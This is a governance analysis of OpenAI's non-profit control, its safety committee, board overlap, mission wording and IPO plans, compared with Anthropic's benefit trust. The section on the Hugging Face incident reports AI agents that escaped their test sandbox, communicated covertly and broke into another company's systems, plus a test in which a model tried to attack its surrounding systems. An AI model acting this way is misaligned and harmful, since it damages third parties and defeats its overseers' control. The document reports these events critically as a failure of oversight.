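The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the part of the Foundation that applies the rule. It was much less independent at first. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, Altman was a member and its job was to make recommendations to the full board. In September OpenAI reorganised it under the computer scientist Zico Kolter, without Altman, and gave it authority to delay releases. Peters, in The Verge, listed the other members as D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman.

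The 2025 agreements keep the SSC inside the Foundation. The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's concerns range from models that could help make weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health.

### If the committee objects to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a policy from April 2025, sets out how the company decides whether to release a new model. Staff first run automated tests for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body with members from several parts of the company. This group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, ask for more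 evidence or recommend stronger safeguards. The company's leadership then makes the final decision.

That decision is final only within the company. Company leaders also brief the SSC on the safety evaluations for major releases. Reporting on its voluntary safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require further safeguards or halt a model's release even if the advisory group and the company's leaders are satisfied, and even if the model falls below the thresholds at which the company's own policy would require more. Paragraph 9 supports this power with a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The company's managers can argue with the SSC and supply more evidence, but neither they nor the company's board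 has the right to overrule it. The board must in any case decide safety questions based only on the mission.

The Foundation's full board gave the SSC its authority through a written resolution in September 2024, and a board can normally change its own committees. The memorandum requires the Foundation to notify California before materially changing the SSC's authority, and abolishing the power to halt releases would break the agreement. Apart from the conditions on the chair, the memorandum has no similar notice rule for replacing the committee's members. So the SSC should win a single dispute with the company, but the board might replace its members if they keep winning disputes against the other directors' wishes.

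The company could also argue that a dispute is not about safety. The committee's remit clearly covers a delay over weapons risks, but it is less clear whether it covers a delay because a new advertising feature might exploit lonely users, even on Kolter's broad view. The contract presumably defines the boundary, but OpenAI has released neither the contract nor the 2024 resolution.

#### What the committee gets to know

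The SSC's chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The chair also receives everything the company regularly sends its directors, and any further information they get on safety and security. This is much better access than the directors had in 2023, who said they learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. But the chair mostly sees only what the company's board sees, and so may not hear of a problem that staff do not report to that board.

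Under paragraph 13, the company must give the Foundation the services and resources it reasonably requires, free of charge, including access to staff, models and advanced research. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could use this right to have engineers explain a test result directly, or to repeat the test with its own experts, if the Foundation's board supports the request.

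### The committee's record

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that at other times its questions or requests for more data had incidentally held up a model. He also said there had been no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

This is the best evidence that the SSC does more than approve what the company submits to it. It is also a partial answer to Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. The claim that it had never done so was already doubtful, given what the board tried to do in 2023.

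But nobody has said publicly which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The delays could have been anything from a week's wait for a missing test report to a three-month halt over a real danger. Without these details, the lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. The company may respect the committee's judgement, or the committee may never have asked it to give up much.

The committee's members are also part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired several people to make grants. As of September 2026, the Foundation had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the non-profit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

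Taylor was answering a question about safety researchers, and it makes sense for the company to employ most of them. The committee probably needs a few full-time staff who can read a technical safety report, notice what is missing and know whom to ask, though it does not need its own laboratory. Four or five directors with other jobs can't do that work for a company with thousands of employees, and paragraph 13 already gives the Foundation a way to get help.

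### Two boards with mostly the same members

Nearly all the Foundation's directors are also directors of the company. In October 2025, Kolter was the only exception. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success moving together.

The two roles carry different duties. A person owes loyalty to the mission and the public as a Foundation director, but as a company director has to balance the mission against shareholders' interests on everything except safety and security. If the company wanted the Foundation to approve the sale of a valuable division, most of the people deciding would already have voted for the sale as company directors. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on the two sets of duties.

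Not For Private Gain also argues that if the directors who sit on both boards are loyal mainly to the company, the Class N shares do little for the mission. The shares would chiefly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft, much as founders of technology companies use special shares to keep control. The campaign cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering such powers to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk.

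#### Christiano's appointment

Both states required the Foundation to appoint, within a year of the deal, a second director who sits only on its board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. He led OpenAI's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and worked on testing advanced models for the US government. The Foundation announced that he would also join the SSC and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He keeps his government post but will recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

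Christiano is an uncomfortable choice for OpenAI. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports his warning that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also has the safety experience that Rosie Campbell found missing among the directors appointed after the 2023 crisis.

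The *OpenAI Report Card*, a watchdog's assessment of the first year, was more critical. It rated OpenAI as having met the minimum requirements for non-profit control but not their intent, because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sat on both boards. In July, OpenAI had added two more directors to both boards, the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince.

California's paragraph 14 calls for "at least one current NFP director", besides the SSC's chair, to serve only on the non-profit's board. Read literally, this seems to require someone already on the non-profit's board in 2025 to leave the company's board. OpenAI itself had written that a second Foundation director would "transition" to that position. It appointed a newcomer instead, which left the existing overlap between the two boards unchanged. Delaware's version, as summarised by Delaware News (2025), has the same aim,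 and the *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement.

#### Outside interests

Paragraph 15 requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. An independent director may not be an employee or manager, or have a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. The company's board decides who qualifies as independent. Paragraph 16 requires committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations, each made up only of independent directors.

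If the test only rules out employees, OpenAI passes easily, because Altman is the one employee on the board. Several other directors have business ties that make a stricter test harder to pass:

- Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that is also an OpenAI business partner.
- D'Angelo, Altman and Brockman have held personal stakes in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a contract with OpenAI worth $20 billion about two months after the recapitalization. (Brockman is no longer a director.)
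- Vélez and Vince run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website.

Altman's interests are the largest. The *OpenAI Report Card* says he has stakes worth more than $2 billion in total in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Most of that is his roughly $1.7 billion stake in Helion, a fusion energy company that has been in talks to sell power to OpenAI.

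The report card calls this a pattern of self-dealing, which goes further than the facts it lists, since they do not show whether the people concerned stayed out of the decisions. The independence requirement is still weak protection when the board applies it to its own members, as the list shows. OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy or confirmed who sits on the independent committees. Not For Private Gain rates the company "potentially noncompliant" on independence, which seems fair.

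### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious test of the structure so far came in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. The break-in was not part of the agents' assigned tasks.

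For a judgement on oversight, the weeks before the attack matter more than the attack itself. Not For Private Gain gives this sequence:

- In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents which were supposed to be isolated were communicating, but did not understand the significance.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them was not required.
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on 7 July.
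- After the attack, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in.

OpenAI largely accepts the criticism of how its staff responded. Its technical report described several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

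There is no public record of whether the SSC knew about any of the earlier problems. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the committee was overseeing the review of the incident, but that describes its role afterwards. If staff never told the directors about the earlier problems, the committee's information rights were too weak to help. If staff did tell them, the committee had a chance to act and either did not intervene or intervened without success. It seems more likely that staff did not tell them, because the people closest to the tests had judged the problem to be minor.

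The incident also happened before any release. The SSC's clearest power, to halt a release, offers little protection against a model that does harm during internal testing. The committee's remit also covers model development, so it could probably have demanded safer test environments. But the company has to bring a model to the committee before a planned release, and may not have to before a routine internal test.

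OpenAI's written policies leave some of the same gap. The *Preparedness Framework* covers some models that only staff use. In May 2026 the company published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules. According to Not For Private Gain, it applies largely to models released outside the company.

#### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company would also revise its framework. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in the framework. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. OpenAI released Astra two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

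OpenAI argues that this showed the system working. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes delays to the model's development and release while staff strengthened its safeguards. In a test based on the July incident, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. The large training run restarted on 28 August, after new security requirements were in place.

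In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI had promised an update before any model reached the Critical level. Not For Private Gain objects that Astra reached that level first, so OpenAI was choosing safeguards and judging whether they were sufficient at the same time, under pressure to release. The campaign rates the company "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, though it has no direct evidence that anyone weighed profits in a safety decision.

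The pauses are evidence of caution, because they must have been expensive, but they are weaker evidence of non-profit control. *Path to Astra* presents them as the company's own decisions and does not mention the SSC. The committee may have insisted on the pauses, approved them or only heard about them, and these would be very different tests of the governance structure.

### The planned share listing

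OpenAI still intends to sell shares to the public. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reported in June that the company had confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO). OpenAI said then that the listing might take a while because some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company.

In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 because of safety and alignment work, calling it an "ill-advised moment" to go public (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). By November he was saying that OpenAI would list sooner or later, but that a private company had more freedom in decisions about safety (askanews, *OpenAI, Altman*). OpenAI is now expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

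Altman's remarks don't quite fit the mission-only rule. If directors really ignore shareholders' interests on safety, it should matter little whether those shareholders bought their shares privately or on an exchange. His caution suggests he expects public investors to make a difference anyway, through the share price, the press and the company's ability to raise money.

OpenAI is already under some pressure to raise revenue. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, put annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* describes a memo in which Brockman told staff that revenue would be their most important business metric and that they should resist pressures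 that get in the way of the mission.

The Class N rights last as long as the Foundation holds the shares, and nothing in the California memorandum ends them when the company lists. Many listed companies have a special class of stock that keeps control with a founder or a family. To remove the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, the company would have to change its charter, which would need the Foundation's consent. The Foundation would have to give California at least 21 days' notice before consenting.

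So the rights should survive a listing unless the Foundation agrees to weaken them. The risk is that bankers or large investors ask for this as a condition of a good price, and that the Foundation's board, made up mostly of company directors, agrees. New shares would also dilute the Foundation's ordinary stake, making the shareholders' two-thirds vote a little easier to reach.

The SSC's position is less certain because its approval right depends on an unpublished contract. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that this contract and the Class N powers will continue after the listing. The terms of the offering are still private. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* explains that the company must publish its registration statement at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, so the public may have only a few weeks to check what the Foundation has agreed to.

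## How a mission is fixed and how it gets changed

OpenAI's special shares and safety committee exist to protect its mission, so their value depends on what the mission is and who can change it. A non-profit lab usually states its mission in several places, often in slightly different words. The table ranks these statements from hardest to easiest to change.

| Where the mission appears | Who can change it | Who can object |
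|---|---|---|
| Dedication of assets to charity | A court, or the board if the attorney general does not object | The attorney general |
| Purpose clause in the certificate of incorporation | Usually the board, by a vote and a filing with the state | The attorney general, especially if existing assets would go to the new purpose |
| Bylaws | Usually the board | Dissenting directors; the attorney general if the change breaches a duty |
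| Published charter | Whoever published it | Anyone in public, almost no one in court |
| Mission line in the tax return | The board and the officers who file the return | The tax authority, if the line is false |
| Web page | Staff | No one with any legal power |

The dedication of assets ranks above the purpose clause because amending the clause does not free existing assets for new uses. A Delaware charity's board can generally amend the clause, but the attorney general can object if the board spends property received for the old purpose on something else. OpenAI pledged that all its assets are "irrevocably dedicated" to its purpose, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

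OpenAI has rewritten its purpose clause before. The 2015 certificate included an aim of open-sourcing technology for the public benefit "when applicable", which the present clause omits. The memorandum with California would not clearly stop another rewrite. Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission, but no matching rule covers changes to the Foundation's own certificate. To stop such a change, California and Delaware would have to rely on their general powers over charities.

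Other countries make a mission harder to change. A British charity that is a company needs the Charity Commission's written consent to change its objects. In a German association such as LAION, every member has to agree to a new purpose unless the association's rules set a different requirement.

Bylaws seldom state a mission, but they can change how well a board can defend one. OpenAI's October 2025 bylaws made its chief executive harder to dismiss but did not change the wording of the mission.

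### What dropping "safely" changed

In its tax returns for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2024 return, which came out in November 2025, it described the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A scholar of non-profit accountability, writing in The Conversation, sees the change as a sign that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety.

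Editing the mission line on a Form 990 has very little legal effect, because the line describes a purpose rather than creating one. An organisation must report significant amendments to its certificate under a separate question on the form. Under paragraph 3 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, the purpose in the non-profit's certificate did not change in the recapitalization, and the company adopted an identical mission.

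The new line is also closer to the legal text than the old one. The company's certificate, quoted in CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, has the same wording plus a phrase about conducting or funding AI research. The new line is an improvement in one respect, because the old one made building the technology the mission, and Not For Private Gain's lawyers have long insisted that building it is not the mission.

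The old wording has some value as evidence if a court ever has to decide what OpenAI's directors understood by benefiting humanity. Two years of returns, signed under penalty of perjury, link that benefit to safety and to freedom from the need for profit. Those returns remain on record, but OpenAI can now cite a later one, with the edited wording, against them.

The critic's better point is that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety if neither the Foundation's certificate nor the company's includes it in the mission. Delaware's officials seem to have interpreted the mission more broadly. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* describes it as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology". But this is a regulator's description, and the company's mission clause, as CNA quotes it, has no such phrase.

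Because the certificate omits the word "safely", a director applying the mission-only rule on safety can defend a risky release by its benefits to humanity alone. If the word were added, the director could still cite those benefits but would also have to explain why the release was safe.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the criticism of the edit directly. In its May 2025 letter to California, months before the return came out, it maintained that it was and would remain fully compliant with its legal obligations. Legally, probably nothing has changed. OpenAI's website still says the mission "requires simultaneously advancing AI's capability, safety, and positive impact in the world". But a web page is easy to edit, and this wording makes safety one of three things to advance together, which is weaker than making it a condition on the other two.

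### The promise to stop competing

The OpenAI Charter of 2018 is much more specific. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. Its stated concern was that the late stages of development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

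TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Dario Amodei wrote most of the Charter while at OpenAI. He now runs Anthropic, which is one of the most likely candidates for the project that OpenAI would have to assist under the Charter.

The trigger is hard to apply when the leading labs are close together. Suppose OpenAI's researchers give Anthropic a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years and give their own company 55 percent. Anthropic passes the suggested threshold, but OpenAI could reasonably deny that Anthropic will build AGI first. OpenAI's definition of AGI also leaves room for argument, since a model may excel at programming and be of little use in a hospital. OpenAI would have to judge that a competitor's values were sound as well, and a lab that believes it is more responsible than its competitors will rarely find that all the conditions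 hold.

The Charter does not name anyone to judge this, so the decision falls to the company's managers and board. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could try to claim authority over it, because whether to keep competing is plausibly a question of safety. The directors would then have to ignore the shareholders' losses. The company could reply that choosing whom to compete with is commercial strategy.

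The Charter's promise to help a competitor looks very hard to enforce. Not For Private Gain reads the restructuring agreements as requiring the company to adopt the Charter. But the memorandum states only that the company "will publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use". California could probably go to court if OpenAI took the Charter down. To force OpenAI to help a competitor, the state would have to persuade a judge to decide which lab was closest to AGI and whether it deserved assistance. The competitor itself has no contract under which it could sue. The Foundation could replace the company's directors with people willing to honour the promise, but the overlap between the two boards makes that unlikely.

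OpenAI would face practical obstacles even if it wanted to comply. Assistance might mean handing over researchers, computing power or unpublished methods in which outside investors have a large stake. An agreement not to compete between two of the biggest sellers of AI could also break antitrust law. The closest OpenAI is known to have come to such a step was in November 2023, when its directors briefly discussed merging with Anthropic, but they were trying to find new leadership in a crisis.

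In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the commitment and to describe how it has prepared to meet it. Until OpenAI does so, the clause is best treated as a record of what OpenAI's leaders intended in 2018.

### What irrevocable dedication protects

A charity with irrevocably dedicated assets can still sell a patent, a building or a whole business if it gets a fair price and uses the money for its purpose. Dedication therefore protects the value of the assets more than the work the charity was doing with them, and it fails to protect that value when the price is too low.

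American regulators faced this problem when non-profit health insurers became for-profit companies. The Conversation gives the example of Health Net, a Californian insurer that converted in 1992. Regulators made it transfer 80 percent of its equity to a separate health foundation, which became the majority owner. Blue Cross of California did something more like what OpenAI did. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and at first offered little to charity. After pressure from regulators and consumer groups, a 1996 settlement endowed two health foundations with about $3 billion.

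The principle behind these cases is that the charity should get the full value of what it gives up, and an independent body should hold the proceeds. A coalition of Californian non-profits wanted the attorney general to hold OpenAI to at least this standard and make it transfer all its assets to an independent non-profit.

Comparing the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent with Health Net's 80 percent is unfair to OpenAI, however. Health Net was a non-profit with no outside shareholders before it converted, whereas OpenAI's investors already had a claim on its profits that ranked ahead of most of the non-profit's claim. The proper benchmark for the foundation's 26 percent is the value of the rights the non-profit gave up in the recapitalization.

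The non-profit's claim to profits above the caps is hard to value, and its direct control of the company and of AGI had no market price. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. In paragraph 22 of the memorandum, California relied on OpenAI's representation that the terms were fair or reasonable to the non-profit "from a financial point of view". The memorandum gives no figures to support this, so it does not show whether the Foundation got full value.

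Even a full price might not have been enough for the Foundation to carry out its purpose. When a health insurer converts, its foundation can spend the money on clinics and medical research, which serves much the same purpose as before. But OpenAI's purpose concerns how a particular technology turns out. A very rich foundation that had lost all influence over the leading developer could fund good work and still be unable to do what its founders set it up to do. That is a reason to value the Foundation's remaining control separately from its shares.

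### Changing a purpose in court

A charity can ask a court to change its purpose under a doctrine called cy pres, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible". The charity has to show that its current purpose has become impossible, unlawful or impracticable. Many American states now also allow a change if the purpose has become wasteful. The attorney general represents the public in the case. If the court agrees that the purpose has failed, it approves a new one close to the original.

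Suppose a donor gives a lab $20 million to build a speech recognition model for Breton, and another lab then releases an excellent one for free. A court might let the first lab spend the money on Breton translation, but it would be unlikely to let the lab spend it on a general-purpose chatbot.

Courts can be strict about letting a charity change its purpose. Beryl Buck left oil shares worth roughly $10 million for the needy and other charitable purposes in Marin County, California. The shares then rose to several hundred million dollars. The foundation managing the money asked to spend some of it elsewhere in the San Francisco area, since Marin was one of the richest counties in the country. In 1986 the court refused because the money could still be spent in Marin, even if it could have done more good elsewhere.

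For an AI lab, the more likely problem with cy pres is that it never applies. A purpose as broad as OpenAI's can hardly become impossible, so a board that wants to do something different can reinterpret it without asking a court. Not For Private Gain's *November Update* says it is unclear whether the non-profit would have kept the same mission under OpenAI's abandoned plan to turn it towards health care, education and science. OpenAI could have argued that such work was a way of making sure AGI benefits humanity, and the purpose clause is vague enough to make that argument plausible.

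A narrow purpose is easier to enforce but more likely to need changing. If a charter commits a lab to publishing all its model weights, anyone can see when the lab breaks that commitment.

### Veto shares, purpose trusts and benefit corporations

Veto shares, such as the OpenAI Foundation's Class N stock, stop a company from changing certain terms without the holder's consent. They give strong protection against a hostile investor but none if the holder agrees to the change.

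In a purpose trust, trustees hold property for an aim instead of for named people. The American clothing company Patagonia uses one to hold its voting shares. Because the trustees can't sell the shares for their own benefit, they have little financial reason to drop the aim. But there is no beneficiary to sue them if they neglect it. How well such a trust works depends largely on who chooses the trustees, who can dismiss them and how the trust agreement can be changed.

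PBC status is the weakest of these devices. CNA explains that a Delaware PBC must state a public benefit in its charter, balance that benefit against the interests of shareholders and affected people, and report on its progress at least every two years. No law requires an independent audit. Only shareholders who hold a minimum stake can sue over the balance, and courts have decided very few cases. Shareholders can also vote to turn the company back into an ordinary corporation, which in Delaware now normally requires a simple majority.

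PBC status gives directors room to resist a high bid for the company. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Twitter's sale to Elon Musk. Twitter's directors could not have turned Musk down just because they thought he would run the site badly, since he offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a PBC could have weighed that concern against the price. A Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that a PBC up for sale need not get the highest reasonable price, but its directors may still decide to accept the high bid.

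### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with a purpose trust. No charity controls it, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to do a similar job to the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The prospectus for Anthropic's share listing on 19 November 2026 disclosed much more about how the trust works.

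The trust holds a single Class T share, which carries no right to profits and which it cannot sell. Most summaries, including NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), give it the power to appoint four of the seven directors. La Nación's more detailed account divides the seats like this:

- The trust elects three directors by itself.
- Ordinary shareholders elect another three. The seven co-founders control these votes, because their single Class F share always carries 50.1 percent.
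- The trust nominates the seventh director, but can neither appoint nor remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

The seventh director therefore has the deciding vote when the trust's directors and the founders' directors disagree. Suppose the trust's three directors wanted to dismiss Amodei over a safety dispute and the founders' three opposed them. The trust could replace its own three with tougher people, but it would still have only three votes. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive.

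The founders' share was added after the first draft of the prospectus, according to a comparison of the drafts in Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). If the founders cannot agree among themselves, the share's votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's. The share has no expiry date but does lapse eventually, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

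#### Who can dissolve the trust

Before the listing, outsiders could not tell how anyone might remove the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no provision in the company's certificate for overriding it. The certificate allowed conversion of the Class T share only with the trust's consent, so any other route had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust arrangement without the trustees' agreement, a provision that *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes as a "failsafe". Under the 2026 terms NPR reports, dissolving the trust requires approval from all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights.

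This protects the trust well against outside investors, since a single founder can block them, but less well against insiders. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a fight over whether to delay a model. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, and the staff together hold an estimated $232 billion, so a costly delay would hurt the people whose votes could remove the trust. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which weakens their financial motive to oppose the trustees but does not remove it.

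Nobody can take away the OpenAI Foundation's special shares without its consent, whereas Anthropic's trustees could lose their powers against their will. But the Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI stock, while the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic's success. OpenAI also has a committee with an explicit right to stop a release. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas said he had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's documents to leave such decisions to the board. He called the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

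### Does every structure follow the market?

Lévesque (2026) argues in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that none of these arrangements matters much. She wrote the study for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and compares Google, an ordinary company, with OpenAI and Anthropic. All three claim to benefit humanity, but she argues that they "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle any conflict in favour of financial interest. Her explanation is that AI is expensive, so a developer has to keep raising money to train and run its systems, whatever its legal form.

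Both OpenAI and Anthropic changed their unusual structures around a large fundraising, which supports her argument. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would have turned the investment into debt unless it became a more conventional company, according to The Conversation. It removed its profit caps a year later. Anthropic's founders gained their controlling vote as the company prepared to sell shares to the public.

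Cloud contracts also put pressure on a company's mission. A company with commitments as large as Anthropic's can't leave the market to protect its mission, even if its trustees want it to. Anthropic has committed to spend about $450 billion on cloud contracts over the next seven to ten years, an average of at least $45 billion a year, and most of that can't be canceled, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, or about $44 billion at an annual rate.

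Some of the companies' decisions are hard to reconcile with Lévesque's claim that they resolve *any* tension in favour of money. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the US government responded by designating it a supply chain risk. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking ability. CNA reported in September that OpenAI had scrapped a model's release over security concerns.

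A defender of the thesis can answer that restraint is often good business. A model that helped criminals break into banks would drive away its developer's customers and invite regulation. A leader also has less to lose by waiting, and Gadinis told NPR that Anthropic delayed Mythos when it felt it was ahead of its competitors. These are fair points, but they make the thesis almost impossible to refute, because any release can be explained as putting profit first and any delay as caution that was profitable.

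A better test would compare how companies with different structures handled costly choices in similar circumstances. Google would be the natural control. If it held back dangerous models as readily as the other two, the special shares and trusts would seem to add little. But few such comparisons are possible, because the three companies have different products and models.

The outcome at OpenAI also counts against a purely financial explanation. Its investors wanted a conventional company, but OpenAI dropped its plan to end non-profit control while two attorneys general were reviewing the plan. The attorneys general could put pressure on OpenAI because the assets belonged to a charity, so the original legal form made a difference despite market pressure.

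Lévesque studied companies that had already chosen to compete at the most expensive end of AI, whereas Ai2, EleutherAI and METR have no shareholders to satisfy. Her argument is convincing about what happens to a mission once an organisation depends on investors, but it does not establish that the structure makes no difference to individual decisions. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and raised another $107 billion around its listing, so it can afford to delay a model for several months if the people in charge want to.

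### Reasons to leave a mission open to change

Founders who make a mission very hard to change assume that it will remain the right one. OpenAI's original aim of sharing its technology is a good reason to doubt that assumption. In 2015, openness looked like a way to stop one company from controlling AI. Some models can now find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, and a charity with an unbreakable duty to publish everything would have to give those models to anyone who asked. Whatever OpenAI's motives for dropping the aim, a rule against ever reconsidering it would have been a bad one.

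Anthropic gave a similar reason for its failsafe in 2023. It regarded the trust as an experiment and expected to find mistakes in the design, so it let stockholders correct them by a supermajority that would rise as the trust gained power. In its 2026 filing, Anthropic again cites the need for long-term flexibility, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Rules that lock in a good purpose can also protect bad trustees.

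The people who ask for flexibility to change a mission often stand to gain from the change. OpenAI removed its profit caps when the enormous profits they were meant to limit had begun to look possible. A mission that is easy to change when it becomes expensive gives little protection to anyone who relied on it. In the Glaeser and Shleifer model, buyers and donors who expect the founder to convert the non-profit to a for-profit later give it less credit from the start.

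Founders can avoid some of this conflict by making the broad aim hard to change and the methods easy to change. "Make AI research useful to the public" will probably still make sense in 30 years, while "publish all weights" may not. The drawback is that a broad aim permits almost anything, as OpenAI's clause illustrates.

It is therefore more useful to be strict about who must agree to a change. A change should require consent from people who do not stand to profit from it, after enough public notice for others to object. OpenAI's arrangement meets this standard only in part. California's attorney general gets advance notice of a change to the company's mission and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. But the notice goes only to the attorney general, and most of the directors whose consent the company needs also sit on the company's board.

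## Who can enforce a non-profit lab's duties

If a company's directors break their duties, its shareholders can sue them. A non-profit has no shareholders, and the people who benefit from a charity's work usually have no right to sue either. OpenAI's purpose is to benefit humanity, so a rule that let every beneficiary sue would let anyone in the world sue. The power to enforce a non-profit's duties belongs mostly to public officials, though a few people close to the organisation also have it.

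Fellow directors are one exception, since many American states let a director sue the others for misusing charitable assets. Such suits are rare because a director who loses an argument can resign, whereas suing takes years of work and any money recovered would go to the charity, not the director.

### Attorneys general

In the United States, state attorneys general are the main enforcers. California law gives its attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charities, including those from other states that do business or hold assets in California. The California Department of Justice (2025) relied on this law in its memorandum with OpenAI, a Delaware corporation based in San Francisco. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware non-profits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes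 review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

An attorney general can demand documents, object to a deal and go to court. A judge can then block the deal, remove directors, make them repay losses, or dissolve the charity and give its assets to another charity. New York's attorney general sued the Donald J. Trump Foundation in 2018 over self-dealing and political use of its money. The foundation agreed to dissolve, and in 2019 a judge ordered Trump to pay $2 million to other charities.

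#### The review of OpenAI's plans

Delaware opened its review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert to a for-profit company. In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta asked how OpenAI would move assets out of the charity, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025).

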